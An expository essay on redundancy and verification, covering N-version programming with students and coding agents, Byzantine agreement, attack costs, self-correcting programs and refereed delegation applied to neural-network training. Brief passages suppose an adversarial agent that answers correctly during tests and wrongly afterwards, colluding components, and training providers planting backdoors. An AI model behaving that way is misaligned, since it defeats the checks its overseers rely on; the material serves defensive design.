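With β = 0.1, improving the copies a hundredfold barely changes the benefit. Adding more copies does not help either, because it reduces only the second term.

The students' programs give a rough estimate of β. Knight and Leveson report that groups of three failed at an average rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for single programs. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 18, which corresponds to a β of 5 or 6 percent. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have failed on about one in a million inputs, some 40 times less often than they did. The model is only an approximation here, since no mistake affected all 27 programs.

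### Why testing cannot confirm independence

Even a small β matters when the required error rate is extremely low. For critical aircraft systems, the usual standard was at most one failure in a billion hours. Nobody can test a program for that long, so engineers hoped to measure a moderate failure rate for each version and calculate the combined system's rate from those measurements. Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this calculation.

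Write Eᵢ for the event that version i fails. A vote of three fails when at least two versions do, which has probability

P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2P(E₁ and E₂ and E₃)

If three versions fail independently, the probability that any given two fail together is the product of their individual failure rates. When each version has a failure rate of one in a million, the majority vote has a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹². If failures aren't independent, the probabilities of joint failure have to be measured directly. Each is at most as large as the failure rate of the whole system, so measuring them takes as much testing as measuring the system itself.

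Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of coincident failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, over 300 times higher, a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal none, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

An experiment can therefore show that programs with moderate failure rates are dependent, but it cannot show that very reliable ones are independent enough. Butler and Finelli consider independence a more reasonable assumption for physical hardware faults, because engineers can separate the copies electrically and give them different power supplies. They know of no comparable way to separate the reasoning of programmers. N-version programming may still reach the required reliability, but by their argument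 nobody could establish this by testing.

### When two matching answers are enough

The calculations so far treat every failure alike, but wrong answers can differ from each other. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) compares the usual majority vote with two-of-n voting, which accepts an answer as soon as any two of n copies give it.

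Suppose a question has r possible answers, one of them correct. Each copy fails with probability ε, and a failed copy is equally likely to return any of the r − 1 wrong answers. Two independent copies agree on the right answer with probability (1 − ε)² and on a wrong one with probability ε²/(r − 1). If ε is 0.3 and the question is yes/no, about 16 percent of matching pairs are wrong. With 1,001 possible answers, only about 0.02 percent are wrong, so a match is strong evidence that the answer is correct even though each copy fails 30 percent of the time.

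Accepting two matches also makes the system more likely to find an answer. With five such copies, the probability that at least two are right is 0.97, compared with 0.84 for at least three. McAllister and his co-authors cite earlier work showing that if there are many possible answers and failures are independent, there is no reason to require more than two matches, however many copies are used.

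For intermediate cases, McAllister and colleagues propose accepting the most common answer and breaking ties at random. Adding programs makes this rule more reliable if each program is right with probability above 1/r, where r is the number of possible answers. A strict majority vote requires a probability above one half. In one simulation of five programs with four possible answers, the programs were right 62 percent of the time on average, and the best one was right 81.9 percent of the time. A strict majority vote did worse than that program, at 73.5 percent, while accepting the most common answer did better, at 85.1 percent.

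Shared mistakes weaken all these advantages, because programs with the same fault tend to return the same wrong answer. McAllister and colleagues note that a few very common errors can make a large set of possible answers behave like a small one. Two-of-n voting is especially vulnerable, since two programs with the same mistake may be enough to decide the result. Components that deliberately agree on a wrong answer can exploit the same weakness.

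### Versions written by language models

N-version programming remained rare partly because every extra version needed another team. Language models can now write extra versions cheaply, and researchers are again studying whether those versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

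| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a group of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs individually failed less often than the students', but voting helped them much less. Voting reduced their average failures by a factor of three, compared with about 18 for the students' programs. If the agents' programs had failed independently at the same rates, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures instead of 131.

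Most of the coincident failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle containing them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. It looks like an error in geometry, although Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification. They identify a real ambiguity in two other conditions, which concern angles.

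The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, a random group of three contains at least two of the 18 with probability 0.313, and 0.313 × 419 is 131, the average that Ron and colleagues report. On those inputs, voting reduces average failures only from 157 per program to 131 per group of three. Most of the remaining improvement comes from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Ron and colleagues regard the overall reduction as evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful, but voting helps against an unusually bad program much more than against a mistake that more than a third of the programs share.

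*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems instead of one. The researchers had twelve models solve them in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and checked whether the others failed the same remaining tests. On ordinary inputs, 66 percent of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72 percent did.

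They also measured how often a program, or a vote among several, passed every test for a problem. The average was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. A vote of three achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27 percent when all three programs came from the same model. The comparison assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so it counts differences in difficulty as dependence. Eckhardt and Lee described how such differences make programs fail together, which reduces the benefit of voting as much as any other shared cause.

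Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed how often programs failed together, and switching programming languages changed it only moderately. Using different models helped more, especially when the models were strong. Several of the twelve models were small or older, such as Claude 3 Haiku and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, so the exact percentages may not apply to the best models of 2026. Nogueira and colleagues inspected failing programs by hand and found that even those that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

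## 1980–2003: components that send conflicting messages

A majority vote can fail even when every copy works, if the copies start from different data. If a faulty altitude sensor reports 900 metres to one flight computer, 1,000 to another and 1,100 to a third, the computers will return three different answers even though each calculates correctly, and there will be no majority. This could not happen in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because they gave all their programs the same test inputs. In a working system, every input comes from a physical component, which can fail.

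A fault is Byzantine if nothing limits what the faulty component may do. It may stop, return wrong answers or, like the sensor, send different messages to different receivers. Researchers at SRI International formulated the problem of reaching agreement despite such faults while working on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft. Lamport recalls that until then, people generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that the minimum is four if the faulty processor can send conflicting messages.

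### The generals and their two conditions

Leslie Lamport had noticed that the dining philosophers problem owed much of its fame to its story, so he invented a story about generals for the problem of components that send conflicting messages. He writes that the generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might object.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), generals surrounding a city communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. If every general ends up with the same list of opinions and follows the majority, the loyal generals reach the same decision. A few traitors can then change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is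 bad.

The difficulty is getting the same list to everyone, because a traitor can write "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another. It is enough to solve this for one sender at a time. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

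In a computer, the commander is the source of an input, the lieutenants are the copies, and "loyal" means working. A majority vote needs both IC1 and IC2. IC1 requires all working copies to use the same input, so that they produce the same output. IC2 requires them to use the true input if its source works, so that the output is correct.

Simpler remedies do not work. If all the copies read a sensor from a single wire, a faulty sensor can put out a voltage so close to the cutoff between 0 and 1 that some copies read a 0 and others a 1. Even a working clock can give two copies different times if they read it just as it advances. Adding sensors does not help by itself, because the copies still have to agree on what each sensor reported. Copies that agree can also all be wrong if a broken radar sends them the same wrong value, so Lamport and colleagues recommend several radars as well as a way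 for the copies to agree on their readings.

### Why three generals cannot tolerate one traitor

Consider a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three being a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can explain this in two ways:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.
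- The commander is the traitor and sent "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who is reporting truthfully. IC1 requires the two lieutenants to do the same thing.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases and so must act the same way in both. Lieutenant 1 must obey a loyal commander's order to attack, and therefore must attack whenever the commander's message is "attack", whatever Lieutenant 2 reports. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander's message is "retreat". If a treacherous commander sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates IC1.

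Asking more questions doesn't help, because the traitor can keep lying consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give a rigorous proof in the 1980 paper and show that the result holds even if the processors exchange messages forever.

The result for three generals extends to larger groups. Suppose some method allowed 3m generals to tolerate m traitors. Three generals could then use that method by each playing the parts of m generals. One traitor among the three would control only m parts, which the method tolerates, so three generals could tolerate one traitor. Because that is impossible, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

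Settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower this number. Lamport and colleagues proved that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

### How four generals manage it

With four generals, the lieutenants can outvote one traitor by comparing the orders they received. In the first round, the commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. In the second, each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other two. Every lieutenant then has three reports, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and obeys the majority. A missing message counts as "retreat".

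| Traitor | Reports held by Lieutenant 1 | Reports held by Lieutenant 2 | Reports held by Lieutenant 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3, while the commander orders an attack | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | (traitor) | Both loyal lieutenants attack |
| The commander, who sends attack, retreat and attack | attack, retreat, attack | attack, retreat, attack | attack, retreat, attack | All three lieutenants attack |

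If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay truthfully, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same decision, though they may never find out who the traitor was.

To tolerate m traitors, the method works recursively, with each lieutenant relaying the order by acting as the commander in the method for m − 1 traitors. If the original commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the 3m or more lieutenants are traitors, so the method for m − 1 traitors delivers every relayed order consistently. If the original commander is loyal, at most m lieutenants are traitors, and the true reports outnumber the false ones.

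The number of messages grows quickly. Sending one order takes nine messages when the method must tolerate one traitor among four generals, 156 for two among seven, and 3,609 for three among ten. It also takes m + 1 rounds to tolerate m traitors. Lamport and colleagues cite a result by Fischer and Lynch that no method can always tolerate m traitors in fewer rounds.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes Byzantine failures in real systems and criticizes the many misconceptions that persisted about them. A former Boeing engineer told Lamport in 1997 that the company's passenger-plane designers had taken the problem into account since 1986. Lamport also reports that Boeing's teams for military aircraft and the space station did not understand it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

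### What signatures change

The argument about three generals depends on Lieutenant 2 being able to misreport the commander's order. Signatures prevent this if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without being detected. A treacherous commander can still sign "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. But when the lieutenants exchange messages, both see the two conflicting orders, each signed by the commander. They then know the commander is a traitor, and they act together if they follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict.

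With signatures, the lieutenants can agree on an order however many traitors there are, even if the traitors forge each other's signatures. The method still takes m + 1 rounds to handle m traitors. But when the copies compute something from the agreed input and vote on the results, the working copies must outnumber the faulty ones. Tolerating m faulty copies therefore takes 2m + 1 copies in total, which is the number Lamport gives for systems with signatures.

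How strong the signatures must be depends on the type of fault. To guard against random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues suggest choosing a secret odd number K for each processor and signing a message M with the remainder of M × K after division by P, a large power of two. A broken processor would produce the right signature by accident about once in P attempts. Stopping an intelligent attacker requires cryptography, because anyone with the information to check one of these simpler signatures can also work out K.

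Lamport later complained that engineers had missed this distinction. They rejected designs with 2m + 1 processors because real digital signatures required a lot of computation, and built designs with 3m + 1 instead, even though a simpler signature would have been enough for random failures.

### How many copies each type of fault requires

Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, explains how to apply these results to any service whose output depends only on the sequence of requests it receives. Working copies that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order give the same output. Getting the same requests to every working copy is the generals' problem again, and the number of copies needed depends on what a faulty copy can do.

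| What a faulty copy can do | What the system relies on | Copies needed for m faults | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only stop, in a way others can detect | Every output that arrives is correct | m + 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Return a wrong output | A sound voter, and the same inputs for all working copies | 2m + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Send conflicting unsigned messages | Agreement among the copies themselves | 3m + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

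Triple modular redundancy, the three-way vote from the 1960s, corresponds to the middle row with m = 1. Its three copies are one too few to agree on their inputs without signatures.

The m + 1 copies in the top row are enough only if the rest of the system can tell when a copy has stopped. On an ordinary network, a stopped copy looks the same as a slow one. Paxos, a widely used protocol for keeping copies in step, therefore waits for a majority and needs 2m + 1 copies even if no copy ever returns a wrong answer, according to course slides from the University of Washington.

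### Byzantine agreement on a real network

The signed-message method for the generals problem assumes that a lieutenant can detect a missing message, which in practice means waiting for a fixed time. An attacker can exploit this by slowing down a working computer, which is usually easier than taking it over. The computer then misses its deadlines and looks faulty, so the others may exclude it. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a protocol that never returns a wrong result because of a delay, however long, although delays can still temporarily stop it from returning any result.

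Without deadlines, a system that must tolerate up to m faulty copies needs 3m + 1 copies in total, even with signatures. Faulty copies may never answer, so a system with n copies has to proceed after n − m replies. But the m copies that haven't answered may be working and merely slow, in which case m of the replies received may be from faulty copies. The remaining n − 2m good replies must outnumber those m bad ones, so n must be greater than 3m. If one of three copies may be faulty, for example, the system can wait for only two replies, and one of those might be false. A fourth copy lets it wait for three replies, at least two of which are good.

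In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one copy, the primary, gives each request a number that fixes its place in the sequence. The primary may itself be faulty and give two requests the same number, so the copies check with each other in three phases:

- The primary sends the numbered request to the other copies.
- Each copy that accepts it tells all the others. A copy moves on once 2m + 1 copies, including the primary and itself, support the same request under that number.
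- Each copy then announces that it has reached this point, and executes the request after 2m + 1 copies have announced the same.

Any two groups of 2m + 1 copies out of 3m + 1 share at least m + 1 members, so at least one working copy belongs to both. A working copy never supports two different requests under the same number, so two such requests cannot both get enough support. If the primary stalls, the other copies replace it.

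The person or program that made the request accepts a result once m + 1 copies have sent it. At most m copies are faulty, so at least one of those m + 1 copies is working and the result must be correct.

Castro and Liskov used the protocol to build a file server that was only 3 percent slower than an unreplicated one in a standard test during normal operation. Tolerating a single fault still takes four machines, all storing the files and carrying out the requests.

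### Fewer copies for the expensive work

*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) divides the work between two groups of machines. The first group needs 3m + 1 machines to agree on the order of requests, which it then certifies. Because every copy in the second group then has the same inputs, 2m + 1 copies and a majority vote are enough to execute the requests. The groups can share machines, and each can tolerate a different number of faults.

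The saving is largest if every copy runs a separately written program, because each service has to pay for its own versions of that program, while many services can share a general library for the ordering software. A service needs three versions instead of four to tolerate one fault, and seven instead of ten to tolerate three.

Yin and colleagues also addressed the problem that copying makes data easier to steal. An attacker must corrupt several copies to make the system return a false result, but can steal data by breaking into the weakest one. If an attacker can break into each copy with probability 0.1, independently of the others, then replacing a single machine with four copies that can tolerate one fault lowers the probability of a false result from 0.1 to 0.05. It also raises the probability that at least one copy leaks its data from 0.1 to 0.34.

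Yin and colleagues placed filtering machines between the executing copies and the rest of the system, which pass on only replies that enough copies agree on. This prevents a corrupted copy from sending secrets directly to an accomplice. With this filter, the system was 16 percent slower than an earlier Byzantine file server. A corrupted copy might still leak information through the timing or order of its replies, which they could only partly restrict.

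### Counting corrupted copies instead of calculating probabilities

All these protocols guarantee correct results if at most m copies are faulty, however those copies behave, and guarantee nothing if more than m are faulty. Schneider prefers this to a failure probability because it makes the assumption explicit and separates the design from the quality of its parts. For random faults, a designer can still convert the number of tolerated faults into a probability. If four copies each fail independently with probability ε, two or more fail with probability of about 6ε², or 0.0006 at ε = 0.01. That is twice the error of a three-copy vote with a perfect voter, but it is still quadratic in ε. In general, the system's failure rate falls as ε^(m+1), and *Distributed Consensus Network* (2025) derives the same exponent for wireless networks.

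Frank, Giridharan and colleagues (2026) want to return to probabilities. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, they argue that "up to m faults" oversimplifies how machines fail, and that protocols could be cheaper and more reliable if they used each machine's own failure curve. Such a curve can describe how a disk wears out, but an attacker chooses which machines to break and when, so the machines' past failure rates are a poor guide to attacks.

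The money or effort an attack takes is a more useful measure here. Suppose corrupting one copy takes an amount c. To defeat a majority vote of 2m + 1 copies, an attacker has to corrupt m + 1 of them. This takes (m + 1)c if each copy needs a separate attack, but only c if one attack works on all of them because they share a weakness, such as a software bug or an administrator's password.

| Copies | Random error rate if ε = 0.01 | Cost of attack, separate weaknesses | Cost of attack, one shared weakness |
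|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | c | c |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 2c | c |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 3c | c |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 4c | c |

Going from one copy to seven makes random errors about 29,000 times rarer, but at most multiplies the attacker's work by four. Each extra pair of copies requires two more runs from the defender and only one more break-in from the attacker. The ratio is worse for the protocols with 3m + 1 copies, where the defender needs m more machines than with majority voting but the attacker still needs m + 1 break-ins.

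Most real cases lie between the last two columns. In an August 2003 discussion on the security mailing list Bugtraq, one participant estimated that defeating two different systems takes about twice the effort of defeating one, and that deploying them costs the defender about twice as much. Another replied that the attacker needs somewhat less than twice the effort, because different systems often share design flaws. If each break-in after the first takes half the effort of the first, defeating a three-copy system takes 1.5c and defeating a seven-copy system takes 2.5c.

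Castro and Liskov knew that their guarantee depended on an attacker having to compromise each copy separately. They recommended that every copy run different code on a different operating system, with its own root password and administrator. Separate passwords and administrators are fairly easy to arrange, but different code is harder because separately written programs often contain the same mistakes, and an attacker can search for them instead of waiting for an input to trigger them.

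An attacker can also corrupt the copies gradually, one this year and another the next. Castro's doctoral thesis of 2001 adds a procedure that regularly restores every copy, whether or not it seems faulty. The system then tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the copies are faulty within any short period. To defeat the system, the attacker has to complete m + 1 break-ins within that period. But restoring a copy does not remove the weakness that let the attacker in, so a second break-in may take much less effort than the first.

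Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that probability still has a place in security, and they examine what "independence" between defences means there. A defender rarely knows how much an attacker can spend, but can assign probabilities to the amount. Suppose breaking into one copy costs c, and 10 percent of likely attackers can afford c while 5 percent can afford 2c. With three copies that have separate weaknesses, an attacker must break into two to control the majority vote, so the chance that an attacker can succeed falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The formula for independent failures would give 0.028. The actual chance is higher because the same budget has to cover both break-ins, and an attacker who can afford one is more likely than average to be able to afford another.

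### Why matching answers stop being evidence

Corrupted copies can also coordinate their messages, which weakens any rule that treats agreement as a sign of truth. Castro and Liskov assume that one attacker controls all the faulty copies, as do Yin and colleagues.

Two-of-n voting, which needs only two matching answers, is the clearest example. With 1,001 possible answers and copies that fail 30 percent of the time, a match was almost always right, but only because faulty copies chose their wrong answers at random. If an attacker makes the faulty copies all choose the same wrong answer, about 16 percent of matches are wrong, the same as for a yes/no question. If the two corrupted copies answer first, the attack costs no more than 2c, however many copies are added.

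The protocols of 1999 and 2003 avoid this by requiring m + 1 matching replies, one more than the assumed number of faulty copies. The matching replies prove the result correct only if that assumption is true. In a system of four copies built to tolerate one fault, two corrupted copies can send the same false result with valid signatures, and the requester will accept it.

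## 1990–2013: chosen inputs and checks that need one honest party

An attacker can defeat a vote without corrupting any copy, by finding an input on which the copies already give the wrong answer. Such inputs can exist even when the average error rate is low. The table compares three kinds of copy, all with an average error rate of 10 percent. Any random failures are independent between copies.

| How each copy fails | Average error, one copy | Average error, vote of three | Error on the worst input, one copy | Error on the worst input, vote of three |
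|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the time on every input | 10% | 2.8% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Always, on the same tenth of inputs | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 percent of the time, on the same sixth of inputs | 10% | 10.8% | 60% | 64.8% |

Voting gives the expected benefit only with the first kind of copy. Copies of the second kind are all right or all wrong together, so a vote among them changes nothing. With the third kind, on a sixth of the inputs, wrong copies usually outvote correct ones, and voting slightly raises the average error rate. Nine copies would raise it to 12.2 percent, and it approaches 16.7 percent as more are added, because the majority ends up wrong on every input in that sixth.

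The last two columns apply when an attacker chooses the input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three student programs failed on an average of about 40 in a million random inputs. An attacker who knows one input that defeats a particular group can make that group fail every time. Finding such an input by trying random ones would take about 25,000 attempts, and reading the code may be quicker. Making bad inputs harder to find is a separate goal, which Christiano calls security amplification.

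### Programs that correct their own mistakes

For some mathematical functions, the user of a program can stop an attacker from exploiting the inputs it gets wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed how to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability. Their method runs the program on random inputs and uses the results to work out the answer for the original input.

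Take the function f that multiplies a whole number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keeps the last two digits. It is linear, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), provided that every sum also keeps only its last two digits. Suppose a program P for this function is wrong on five of the hundred inputs, including 58. To find f(58), the user draws a random number r, say 23, and computes

P(x + r) − P(r) = P(81) − P(23) = 67 − 61 = 6

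This is correct, since 7 × 58 = 406, even though P itself fails on 58.

The random number r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so x + r is too, whatever x is. P(r) and P(x + r) are each wrong for five values of r, so a trial can fail for at most ten of the hundred values, and an attacker who picks x cannot raise that number. A majority vote over three trials, each with a fresh r, misses the right answer with probability at most 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³, or 2.8 percent.

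All three trials use the same program with the same mistakes, but they fail independently because the user draws the random numbers independently. N-version programming relied on separate teams for independence, but their programs did not fail independently. Each trial takes two calls, so three trials take six. Seven trials take 14 calls and lower the bound to 0.27 percent. With two calls per trial, voting is sure to help if P is wrong on fewer than a quarter of inputs, because each trial is then right more than half the time.

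The user must first establish that P is right on most inputs, without a trusted program to compare it with. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the two tests that Blum and colleagues devised. The first draws random numbers x and y and checks whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y). In the example, P should multiply by 7, but a program that multiplied by 3 would also pass, since that function is linear too. The second test therefore compares neighbouring inputs, checking whether P(z + 1) equals P(z) + 7 for a random z.

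Warmbrand also gives the number of repetitions for modular multiplication, which multiplies two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a third. A one-time test of about 21,000 calls rejects, with 99 percent certainty, a program that is wrong on at least one input in 16. The corrector then splits both factors at random, so each trial combines four products. With Warmbrand's settings, each answer takes 224 calls for 99 percent certainty and 664 for an error rate of one in a million. These counts are generous, but they hold for every input.

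### Which functions allow self-correction

Self-correction needs a formula that recovers f(x) from the values of f at random inputs. Functions with such a formula are called random self-reducible. Warmbrand's examples include integer multiplication, matrix multiplication and modular exponentiation.

Polynomials of low degree also qualify, in arithmetic modulo a large enough prime. To evaluate a polynomial of degree d at a point x, the user picks a random line through x. Along the line the polynomial depends on a single variable, so its values at d + 1 other points determine its value at x. Each of these points is random on its own, although they all lie on one line.

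Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, credit Richard Lipton with observing that this method works for the permanent of a matrix, which is extremely hard to compute. The permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix is a polynomial of degree 20, so each trial takes 21 calls to the program. The guarantee then holds only if the program is wrong on fewer than one input in 42.

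Most tasks have no known formula of this kind. Many scheduling and routing problems are NP-complete, and Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem had such a formula with all its random inputs chosen in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is an infinite series of ever harder classes of problems, and most theorists consider its collapse very unlikely. Tasks that depend on human judgment usually lack the necessary structure. For example, knowing whether two random contracts are fair does not reveal whether a third one is.

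Finding these formulas used to require a mathematician. *Learning Randomized Reductions and Program Properties* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes Bitween, a tool that runs a program on related random inputs and fits equations to the outputs. In tests on 40 programs, it found all the known formulas and several new ones. One of them calculates the sigmoid, a function common in neural networks, at x from its values at x + r and r. However, a formula for this component does not provide one for a whole network.

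Self-correction also assumes that P is a fixed program that answers each call independently. An adversarial agent with a memory could answer correctly during the tests and wrongly afterwards. It could also subtract r from x + r to find x, and give a wrong answer only for the x it is targeting. Sending the two calls to separate copies that cannot communicate prevents this targeting, because each copy receives only a random number. Erata and colleagues describe the same arrangement as a way to keep x private.

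### Finding the first step on which two servers disagree

A second method, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum call refereed delegation, works for any computation that consists of small, fixed steps. In their 2011 paper, *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, a client with a weak computer hires several servers and trusts none of them. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) extends some of the techniques from Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian's 1997 work on competing provers.

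With two servers, both run the whole computation, and the client accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the client acts as referee. The servers started from the same state and ended in different ones, so there must be a first step at which they diverged. For a computation of 2³⁰ steps, or about 1.07 billion, the search for this step works as follows:

- The referee asks both servers for a hash of the machine's state at the halfway point. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, and finding two different states with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
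- If the hashes match, the referee continues with the second half of the computation. If they differ, the referee continues with the first half.
- Each further round halves the remaining stretch. About a million steps remain after ten rounds, about a thousand after 20 and a single step after 30.
- The servers now agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out the step and sees whose answer is wrong.

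With 32-byte hashes, the two servers send less than two kilobytes in total over the 30 rounds. The final check is also small, because one step of an ordinary program reads only a few memory cells, and a suitable hash lets a server prove what those cells contained.

A dishonest server cannot avoid detection by lying about the intermediate states. The honest server always reports the true state, so the search can only end at a step where both servers start from the true state and reach different results. The referee then computes that step itself and confirms the honest server's result. The referee doesn't count votes, so one honest server can defeat ten dishonest ones that all give the same false answer.

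Tolerating m dishonest servers therefore takes m + 1 servers, compared with 2m + 1 for a majority vote. The result is wrong only if every server is wrong, so for n servers that fail independently, the error rate is at most εⁿ. The table uses ε = 0.01 and assumes a sound voter or referee.

| Copies | Error, majority vote | Highest error, referee | Copies an attacker must corrupt, majority vote | Copies an attacker must corrupt, referee |
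|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no majority if they disagree | 10⁻⁴ | – | 2 |
| 3 | 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 3.42 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 | 7 |

Two servers and a referee have about a third of the error rate of a three-way vote and use two thirds of the computation. The improvement is smaller against an attacker, and it disappears if all the servers share a weakness.

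Refereed delegation requires every step to be deterministic, so that honest servers always reach identical states, and the referee must be able to carry out any single step correctly. The servers must also run the same program, because two separately written programs have no common sequence of states to compare. A mistake in that program therefore never leads to a dispute.

Like the signed-message method for the generals, refereed delegation relies on deadlines. A server that stops answering has to lose the dispute, because otherwise a dishonest server could stall forever. An attacker may therefore win just by delaying the honest server's messages.

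The 2013 paper includes a prototype called Quin, which applies the method to ordinary Windows programs, and reports that it was practical on commercial cloud servers. The paper also gives a one-round protocol that needs no hashes, but it works only for a restricted class of computations that many processors can carry out quickly in parallel.

### Refereeing the training of neural networks

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to machine learning, where a client may pay an outside company to train or run a model. A dishonest company could save money by training for less time than it claims, or plant a backdoor in the model.

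The state of a large network takes up many gigabytes, so hashing it after every training step would be slow. One hash takes around 15 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters. The servers therefore save checkpoints only occasionally. If their results differ, they rerun only the stretch between the last matching checkpoint and the first differing one, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until they have narrowed the difference to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the reruns add less than 6 percent to the original training.

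A training step is still too much work for a weak referee, so the servers next compare hashes for each operation inside the step, such as a matrix multiplication, until they find the first one that differs. The referee then repeats at most this one operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Determinism is harder to achieve because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so two honest servers may return different results. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that uses the same order on all hardware.

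Fixing the order made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model take 67 percent longer on an A100 processor and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. Two servers with A100s would therefore use about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary training run. The main alternative, a cryptographic proof that a single untrusted server did the work correctly, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it verifies. However, RepOps ran only on single processors at 32-bit precision, while developers usually train large models on many processors and often at lower precision.

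If all the servers collude on one false result, the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend servers that are unlikely to collude or to fail together, which would rule out two companies renting the same data centre. Honest servers guarantee only that they ran the model faithfully. If the model gives a harmful answer, they all return it, and the referee has no disagreement to resolve.

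### Debate between AI models

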